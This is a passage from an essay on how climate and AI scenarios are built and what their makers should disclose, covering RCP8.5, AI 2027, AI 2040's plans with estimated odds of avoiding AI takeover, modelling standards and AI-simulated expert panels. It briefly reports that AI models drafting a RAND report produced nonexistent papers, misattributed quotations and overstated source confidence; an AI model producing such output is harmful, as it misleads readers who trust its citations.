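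They also say the worst impacts are still possible. Warming in the High scenario continues after 2100 and by 2150 roughly reaches the level associated with RCP8.5. The climate may also respond more strongly than the median estimate. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme, which oversees the modelling project, says that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

In *The Retreat Continues*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) draws the harsher conclusion that researchers must reconsider tens of thousands of studies that relied on implausible scenarios. He adds that current and pledged policies now lead to less heating than RCP4.5, which advocates used to present as the result of ambitious policy. He expects some people to misuse the High scenario as a new baseline, against its makers' instructions. Pielke counts SSP3-7.0, the next-highest of the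 old scenarios, among those declared implausible, although Van Vuuren and colleagues explicitly call only SSP5-8.5 implausible. The new scenarios do stay below both until 2100.

These two readings conflict less than their tone suggests, and Pielke agrees that the task of cutting emissions is as large as before. Whether an older study is still valid depends on how it used the pathway. A study of what 4.7°C of warming would do to harvests still makes a valid conditional claim. If the study presented the result as the expected harvest of 2100, it assumed the wrong amount of warming. The error could be large. If damage grew with the square of warming, Medium's 2.9°C would cause only 38% as much damage as 4.7°C ((2.9 ÷ 4.7)² = 0.38).

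President Trump posted that a United Nations climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" His post treats a projection as a forecast. RCP8.5 specified the emissions that would produce a given heating, and climate models calculated the warming that would follow. The world is not producing those emissions, but that doesn't show that the calculation was wrong. The criticism does apply to people who called the pathway business as usual. Hausfather and colleagues also note the irony that Trump's administration supports the kind of policy rollback that the High scenario describes.

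### What AI 2027 claims

Unlike RCP8.5, *AI 2027* was intended as a forecast, with "predictive accuracy" as its goal. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that the story is not a recommendation, call it "one of many possible futures" and describe their task as impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war. These statements are consistent, because the best single guess can still be improbable.

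The early chapters of "AI 2027" can claim to be a forecast that readers may score item by item, while its two endings can claim at most to be plausible. By its own account, the part up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027. "AI 2027" treats progress up to five times faster or slower as plausible from that point, so the year's progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. That range covers only the speed, not whether China steals the model or which goals the AIs acquire.

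Readers who took 2027 for the authors' median made a mistake like the one over RCP8.5, because a title travelled further than its footnote.

### What AI 2040 claims

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend the agreement but do not expect it, though they present its effects as predictions. In the announcement, they call the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

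They compare Plan A with other courses that the United States might take. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary by a Japanese AI consultancy, reports the estimates from one of the supplements. The odds that each plan happens are ranges across five authors, and the other figures are Eli Lifland's medians if the United States attempts the plan from early 2029:

| Plan | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by AI | Chance of a great future |
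|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

These plans divide up the possible futures well enough to be assigned probabilities, because a remaining category covers everything else, including a complete halt. The upper figures add up to 125% only because they come from different people.

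The recommendation can hold even if Plan A is unlikely. Suppose a campaign could shift 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. On Lifland's figures, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover would rise by 4.7 points (0.1 × (72 − 25)). But if the same effort could shift 30 points from Plan D to domestic regulation, the gain would be 6 points (0.3 × (45 − 25)), and working for Plan A would be the worse choice. The recommendation therefore depends on how far effort can move each probability, and the table does not include that information. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the precise estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

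The authors' expectations are much gloomier than their story. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people would probably not solve the problems of controlling AI in time. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise the interview, the authors give a 5–20% chance to Plan A "or something like it", which is a slightly broader category than the one in the supplement. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan happens. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

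The predicted effects are conditional forecasts, which are hard to test. The economy in the scenario grows by about 50% in 2032, according to Hamamoto. If the two governments never sign a deal, nobody will find out whether that forecast was right. Some of the technical assumptions are easier to check beforehand, such as the claim that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

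Writing the plan as a story was also meant to test it. The AI Futures Project calls this test scenario scrutiny, and argues that most AI policy proposals fail it when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of how they would succeed. A failed attempt exposes a step that nobody can explain. A finished account shows that the plan is coherent and perhaps possible, but its writers chose the events. One reader commented under the announcement that the scenario assumes politicians will come to see AI safety and competition with China as a single problem, and that it leaves out an obvious alternative, in which the US government takes over the AI companies.

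Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a "wish list", which suits the agreement better than the predicted effects.

### RAND's advice to planners

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to pick a single date to plan around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Officials should likewise choose AI futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, then ask how they would respond. The Centre for Future Generations similarly chose its five scenarios for diversity as well as plausibility.

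Officials can set aside the question of likelihood when the decision is the same for every credible probability. Suppose that preparing for an AI-driven cyberattack costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 5%, so officials whose estimates range from 10% to 50% don't need to agree on a number. If their estimates range from 1% to 50%, they have to consider how likely the attack is. They also need rough odds to divide a fixed budget among several dangers.

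Planners who choose a future because it is demanding may also come to expect it, as many users of RCP8.5 did. RAND's other suggestions reduce that risk. One is to set triggers in advance, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. Another is to ask forecasters conditional questions, because officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance don't know whether anything they do would change it. Sarma and colleagues want to know how timelines would shift under different investments or diplomatic agreements, the kind of comparison Lifland attempted for Plans A to D.

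### Does a model earn a probability that a story does not?

Both storytellers and models can give probabilities, and *AI 2027* gives them for its milestones. When an event has no precedent, it is unclear whether a model's probability rests on better evidence than a storyteller's. Sarma and colleagues point out that historical analogies have limited value for AGI because nothing like it has happened.

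Climate researchers give probabilities for the warming that would follow from a given path of emissions, but not for the emissions themselves, which depend on human choices. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather reports a 5–95% range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C of warming in 2100. The range comes from 841 versions of a simple climate model, all constrained to match past warming and ocean heat uptake. It is conditional on the scenario's emissions, and the historical record could have contradicted the model that produced it.

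Forecasters can similarly separate AI technology from the politics around it. Sarma and colleagues see real predictive value in trends in computing power and in scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources used to train an AI and its performance. The AI Futures Project also separates technology from politics by making its forecast conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

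The technical half of an AI forecast still has a much weaker basis than the physics of warming, because the modellers had no record of AI taking over AI research and based some parameters on their impressions. Their model did not anticipate the speed-up that METR estimated in November, which suggests that even its conditional range was too narrow.

A forecaster who uses such a model therefore also has to judge how likely the model is to be sound. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance of a milestone by 2035. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is sound, and would put the chance of the milestone at 40% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 80% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's estimate for the Automated Coder by about this much, though he did not publish a calculation like this one.

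A model-first scenario can justify a probability only for the parts that past data could have proved wrong. For the rest, its figure is an opinion, as a storyteller's would be. The model does make the opinion easier to examine piece by piece, as with Cotra's biological anchors, whereas a critic who doubts a storyteller's 17% has to ask how the storyteller arrived at it.

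## What should each disclose about how it was made?

Outsiders can examine the parts of a scenario only if its makers disclose them. Kosow treats this openness, or traceability, as a substitute for taking part, because it lets people who were not in the workshop judge whether and how to use the result. Makers would have to disclose their guesses, errors and detours as well as their original design. Kosow reports that futures researchers widely recommend this but rarely do it. Other fields have more detailed rules, some of which have worked better than others.

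### Rules in other fields

Groups that run climate models for CMIP, the international comparison project, must label every data file with a code for the run's starting state, the version of the model's physics, and the emissions and other outside influences it used. A program checks the labels before a data centre accepts the file. The groups also describe their models in writing, but a program can't check whether those descriptions are complete.

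Teams that produce emissions scenarios submit them in a common format to a database that IIASA hosts. Only 1,202 of the more than 2,000 pathways the IPCC received for its 2022 assessment came with enough information to calculate their warming. The format mostly covers results, so a user can look up a carbon price for 2050 without learning why the modellers chose the technology costs behind it.

Ecologists and social scientists use a standard called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) to describe simulations of many interacting individuals, such as animals or households. Modellers explain the model's purpose, what it contains, the order in which things happen, the ideas behind it, its starting state, its input data and the rules of each part. *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) added to the standard links to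 the code and sections on why the modellers chose the design and how they tested it. ODD is widely used, but Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that many descriptions lack the detail needed to rebuild the model without its code.

TRACE, a companion standard to ODD, covers how modellers developed and tested a model. They keep a dated notebook while they work, then use it to document the problem they were asked to solve, the quality of their data, their checks for programming errors, and how well the results match observations they had not used to develop the model. Fewer modellers use TRACE than ODD, probably because the notebook can't be honestly reconstructed after the work is done.

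NUSAP is a system for grading single numbers. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016) lists its five parts as numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Most forecasters already give the first three. Assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a score for where it came from. A common scale for the evidence behind a number gives 4 to a large set of direct measurements, 3 to a small set, 2 to a figure derived from a model, 1 to an educated guess and 0 to crude speculation.

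Kokotajlo's estimate that AI now makes software engineers twice as fast shows how NUSAP works. The numeral is 2, the unit is a multiple of normal speed, and the spread of the evidence is about 1.04 to 4. The assessment might be "one forecaster's compromise between conflicting sources". The pedigree would be 1 or 2, because the sources include a staff survey and a private estimate. Dutch government environmental researchers included NUSAP in their 2003 guidance on uncertainty, but AI forecasters do not use it.

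Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in a model's result comes from each input. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) extends it to "sensitivity auditing" of models that inform policy. An auditor following its seven rules checks whether the mathematics is there to impress, and looks for unstated assumptions and for input ranges narrowed to make the answer look firm. The auditor also expects the modellers to find the most sensitive assumptions before their critics do, work in the open, answer the question that matters to the people affected, and vary all the assumptions together. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) reports that official guidelines on impact assessment and a report by European academies mention the method, though this does not show that anyone carries out the audits.

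The rule about file labels has the best record. A machine enforces it, whereas rules that ask makers to be candid depend on their goodwill.

### What the authors of a story should disclose

A story should state its purpose beside its title, because readers will otherwise assume one. The statement should make clear whether the events are predictions, recommendations or only possibilities for planners to consider. *AI 2040* combines a recommended agreement with predictions about the agreement's effects, so it should state a purpose for each part.

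The order in which a story and a model were written determines whether their agreement is evidence for either. Readers need information like Kokotajlo's account of how each supplement affected *AI 2027*, but he gave it from memory, on a forum, after publication. A dated log with one line for each major change to the draft or the model would take a few minutes a week and answer most such questions.

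Authors should also say which numbers they had before they wrote the story. Unlike a measurement, a figure chosen to fit the story cannot support it. The Centre for Future Generations derived its scenarios' computing figures from their stories, so these figures show what each story implies but do not make any of them more likely. Labelling each number as measured, calculated or chosen for the story would be enough.

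The most useful thing to disclose is what result would have forced a rewrite, and authors should write it down before they run the check. Kokotajlo's test for *AI 2027* was whether the model made 2027 seem implausible, but it had no figure attached, so readers can't tell how demanding it was. If *AI 2027* had required at least a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, both the published model (about 55%) and the corrected one (about 30%) would have passed. If it had required 40%, only the published model would have passed, and programming errors would have decided whether the story survived.

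Authors drop too many branches while writing to list them all, but they should at least give the number of candidates, the rule for choosing among them, and any branch they left out for a reason other than its being unlikely. Readers need this information because they tend to judge how likely an outcome is by how many scenarios contain it. British officials, for example, reported that 13 combinations passed their consistency test and that experts voted for five. A branch that authors abandoned because they couldn't make it work is also informative, such as the ending of *AI 2027* in which people had much longer to make AI safe.

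The authors' interests include money, employers, policies they campaign for, and predictions they have already made in public. Somebody known for predicting AGI by 2027, for example, could lose reputation if the date is wrong. Knowing about an interest helps a reader judge which way an error would probably lean, though the interest does not make a story wrong. Anthropic sells AI, and its institute published the economic scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. The paper names the publisher on its cover and states that the views are the authors' own. A reader might check whether the scenarios flatter the product, although the extreme one, in which nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed, does little to flatter it.

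### What the authors of a model should disclose

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, proposes six things that every dated AI forecast should report:

- the exact target
- the benchmark, its version and how the versions relate
- the AI's set-up, including its tools and computing budget
- the data that connect the measure of progress to the target
- how far the sources depend on one another
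- a test against past data, with its rules fixed in advance

These mostly concern measurement. A reader also needs to know what the modellers did with the measurements.

Both kinds of scenario should disclose which parameters were measured and which were guessed, and whether outsiders can see the evidence. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland raised one parameter, the speed at which AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 because of an evaluation that its makers had not yet published. Kokotajlo based his figure for present coding uplift partly on a colleague's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Both forecasters disclosed these sources, so readers can treat the inputs as reports from trusted colleagues until the evidence appears.

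A list of omitted factors is more useful if it shows which way each would shift the results. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles, financial disruption and advances in robotics among the factors their model omits. They also explain that it cannot produce an explosive acceleration driven by research, so its estimates of AI's effect on innovation are probably too low. Readers can allow for that bias, but the list doesn't show whether the omitted factors would raise or lower growth in 2030.

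Sensitivity results should show what happens when several inputs change together. In Kokotajlo's simple uplift model, the wait for an Automated Coder is 21 months. Lowering the present uplift from 2 to 1.2 adds about 12 months, and lengthening the doubling time from 5 to 10 months adds about 21. Making both changes gives a wait of 66 months, rather than the 54 that adding the separate effects would suggest, because the longer doubling time also applies to the extra doublings. Both inputs also rest largely on the same staff surveys, so they could easily be wrong together.

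Modellers should publish their code, as *AI 2027* did, and say which version of the code and data produced each result. Data versions are easier to overlook. Costa compared the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon measurements for seven AI systems that had both, and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A trend that doubled every 5.5 months on the old scale would therefore double about every 4.6 months on the new one, even though the AIs were the same. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.0 to 5.4 months. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Readers need to know how much of such a change comes from faster AI progress and how much from a change in the measurements.

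Costa also shows how little independent data there is. In a selected set of 62 AI systems, only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, and METR had produced 52 of the 71 main measurements. Forecasters who all use METR's data may agree partly because any error in it would affect them all. Halstead disclosed that other inputs to the August forecasts, such as the data series on computing power, dated from the previous December.

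A forecast should state its conditions in the same sentence as its date. The AI Futures Project has stated its condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, only since its August update, when it also edited the supplementary material to match. The condition is now clear to new readers, but anyone comparing the April and August forecasts also needs the old wording, because the two sets may not have assumed the same condition. Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 applies only under this condition. A reader who thinks there is a 25% chance that governments will delay the milestone beyond that date should lower the estimate to 45% (0.75 × 0.6).

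Finally, modellers should say whether they saw results before they set the inputs. Someone who watches the forecast date move while choosing parameters can drift unintentionally towards the date they already believe. Some physicists avoid this by hiding the result from themselves until they have fixed the analysis. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried something similar, and disclosed the one exception, Lifland's early look at the simple uplift model, in a footnote. Kokotajlo says he guessed his parameters before seeing the results, but he partly deferred to Lifland on the doubling time, so readers should not count the two forecasts as independent. A stronger practice would be to save a dated copy of the first inputs and publish the results the model gave with them.

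A scenario should also disclose adjustments made after the run. Halstead published a rule for one of them, which limits the time from an Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts. Halstead drew a maximum at random for each run (two years, five years, ten years or no limit) and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of runs. An outsider can repeat that calculation, or reject the rule, without guessing at Halstead's intuitions.

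### When AI writes or quantifies the scenario

In the 2026 RAND report on AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues state that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting. The lead researcher supplied outlines and direction, and people reviewed the drafts over dozens of exchanges between October and December 2025. Each co-author then checked every reference independently, partly with AI help. The researchers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and papers that did not exist. Some drafts also overstated how confident a source was.

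Sarma and colleagues' statement goes well beyond the usual single line. Korinek and colleagues say only that they used Claude "as a research and writing assistant", which could mean anything from correcting grammar to suggesting parameter values. But Sarma and colleagues don't say how many errors the checks found, so readers can't estimate how many they missed. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same references, and every error is equally easy to spot. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same, there are about 25 errors in total (20 × 15 ÷ 12). Together the reviewers found 23, so about two remain. RAND could have published such an estimate from its own checks.

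RAND also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the models that drafted the report. Sarma and colleagues saw no pattern of errors leaning in one direction, but they remained alert to blind spots the models might share. They add that it may be impossible to repeat the process exactly, because newer models have replaced the ones they used. Saved prompts and drafts would still let others examine it.

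AI can also take the place of the experts. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, carried out a cross-impact balance analysis of Germany's energy transition to 2050 without a human panel. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs, who had to debate each item and then agree. They chose 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores (15 × 14 × 9), far more than most human panels would have time for. The model also rated its confidence in every score.

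A program then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050, drawing the scores at random around their agreed values, with a wider spread where confidence was low. Next, Gemini played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, who compared four of the paths and chose one. Finally, it played three modelling specialists, who turned the chosen path into inputs for an energy model, such as carbon prices.

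Readers need to know that one model plays all five experts. If five independent people each make errors of typical size 1, the error of their average is typically 0.45 (1 ÷ √5). If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, which seems plausible for one model playing five roles, the average's typical error is 0.96, hardly better than a single expert's. One chart's caption calls the uncertainty ranges "expert-elicited", though it also says that the data come from synthetic workshops.

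The reader would also need the instructions given to the stakeholder panel. Ross and Ross told the panel to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and to justify any exception, so its choice of a net-zero path is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would want. Ross and Ross disclose the instructions in an appendix, but that information belongs beside the result.

The program drew some of the chosen story's events at random, using probabilities that the panel had set. These include the tightening of climate policy in 2045 and the fall in public support by 2050. In prose, the late tightening looks like part of a final push towards net zero. Ross and Ross warn that causal language in the storyline is only an interpretation. Marking each event as random or as a consequence of the scores would prevent most misreadings.

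Ross and Ross published transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the stated reason for any score. But the reason a language model states is not always what produced its answer, and most of Ross and Ross's code is not public. Results from several repeat runs, runs with a different company's model, and a comparison with a human panel on a few of the scores would be more informative. Ross and Ross say extra runs take little effort. One of them works at Google, and they say the paper does not necessarily reflect the views of their employers.

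Abdelwahed and colleagues automate scenario writing without a language model. Their program, Polyscene, is a planner, software that searches for sequences of actions. It generated eight storylines about wars among six countries. An analyst first describes what can happen. For the war scenarios, the researchers defined 65 kinds of action, such as threatening or imposing sanctions, with each one's conditions and effects. They also gave each country goals and named the outcomes that distinguish the scenarios, in this case which pairs of countries are at war. A script set the starting situation from a database of news reports. Polyscene then searched for chains of up to five events in which every country's action serves its goals, responds to another country or prepares a later step, and kept one chain for each possible ending.

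The analyst's choices therefore set the limits on what Polyscene can find:

- **The expected future is missing on purpose.** Every scenario has to challenge what the organisation expects. The expected outcome was peace, so all eight storylines end in war, and a reader who counted them would conclude that war was certain.
- **The maximum length affects the endings.** Four events allow five different endings, five allow eight and seven allow eleven. In a second study, of shipping through the Suez Canal, no storyline includes the factory shutdowns of January 2024, because a shutdown needs at least six earlier events.
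- **The route to each ending is partly arbitrary.** The program keeps the first chain it finds. In the storyline that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support against Russia. Only the ending should count as a result.
- **Cut-off points shape the starting situation.** Two countries count as at war if each used force against the other at least 280 times in a week of news reports. The researchers set such limits using eight pairs of countries in 2020, and say that one of these, India and China, still came out wrong.

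Abdelwahed and colleagues disclose all of this and promise to release the code. They also left the 2021 Suez Canal blockage out of their count of successes because they had used it to set the limits. Polyscene is easier to check than a simulated panel in one respect, since the same inputs always give the same storylines when it runs on a single processor thread.

### Two specimen statements

These statements are short enough to print on the first page. They use the data-centre examples from the opening section, with some invented details. The first is for the Build-out story.

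> This story describes one way data centres' electricity use could grow by 2035. It is not a forecast. The author started from the IEA's figure for 2025, wrote the plot, and then chose 2,400 TWh for 2035 because it felt right. A check against the grid gave a ceiling of about 1,620 TWh, so the author added gas plants to the story, cut the figure to 1,800 TWh and kept the plot. The author would have abandoned the story if the ceiling had been below 1,000 TWh. The author dropped a version in which chips become far more efficient because it was less dramatic, although it is no less likely. No AI wrote any of the text. The author owns shares in a company that makes gas turbines.

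The second is for the equation.

> This model projects data centres' electricity use in 2035, assuming steady growth within each five-year period and no new laws restricting construction. The 2025 figure is the IEA's estimate. Both growth rates are guesses, the earlier one guided by past growth of 12 to 17% a year. The model leaves out the grid, which probably makes the result too high. Raising the earlier rate by one standard deviation moves the median from 1,320 to 1,530 TWh, and doing the same to the later rate moves it to 1,780 TWh. After seeing the first results, the author increased the later rate's standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.06, which widened the 80% range from 960–1,820 to 860–2,030 TWh. The code and both sets of inputs are public.

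### Does anybody read disclosures?

Many readers will skip these statements. *AI 2027* had a footnote saying that its authors' median was later than 2027, but newspapers still treated 2027 as the forecast. The Citrini memo's preface said that it was not a prediction, and share prices fell anyway.

Disclosure can do harm. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. A long technical appendix may also impress readers the way a meaningless equation does. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which describes a system that makes AI forecasters show how they built each forecast,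 warns that the resulting report does not guarantee reliability.

The effect of a disclosure depends partly on where it appears and what it contains. The *AI 2027* footnote was easy to miss, but a subtitle giving the authors' median would have been hard to leave out when quoting the scenario. Anyone can claim a rigorous method, while a rewrite threshold or a dated set of first inputs can embarrass its authors later. Such items are more likely to lower a reader's confidence than to raise it.

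Not every reader has to check the code. Titotal's critique reached many people who never opened it, and led to corrections in the model. This required both disclosure and a capable outsider with time to spare, whom most forecasts don't attract. The coin-jar experiment suggests that declaring conflicts of interest, in particular, is not enough, which supports RAND's call for independent institutions to test influential models.

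Voluntary rules will probably not be enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that disclosure standards in that field have become more precise but that few people check whether researchers follow them. Funders and publishers could reject work that lacks the basic items, as the climate data centres do. They cannot easily check whether a statement of purpose is honest, but they can check that it exists, that the code runs, and that the inputs are dated.
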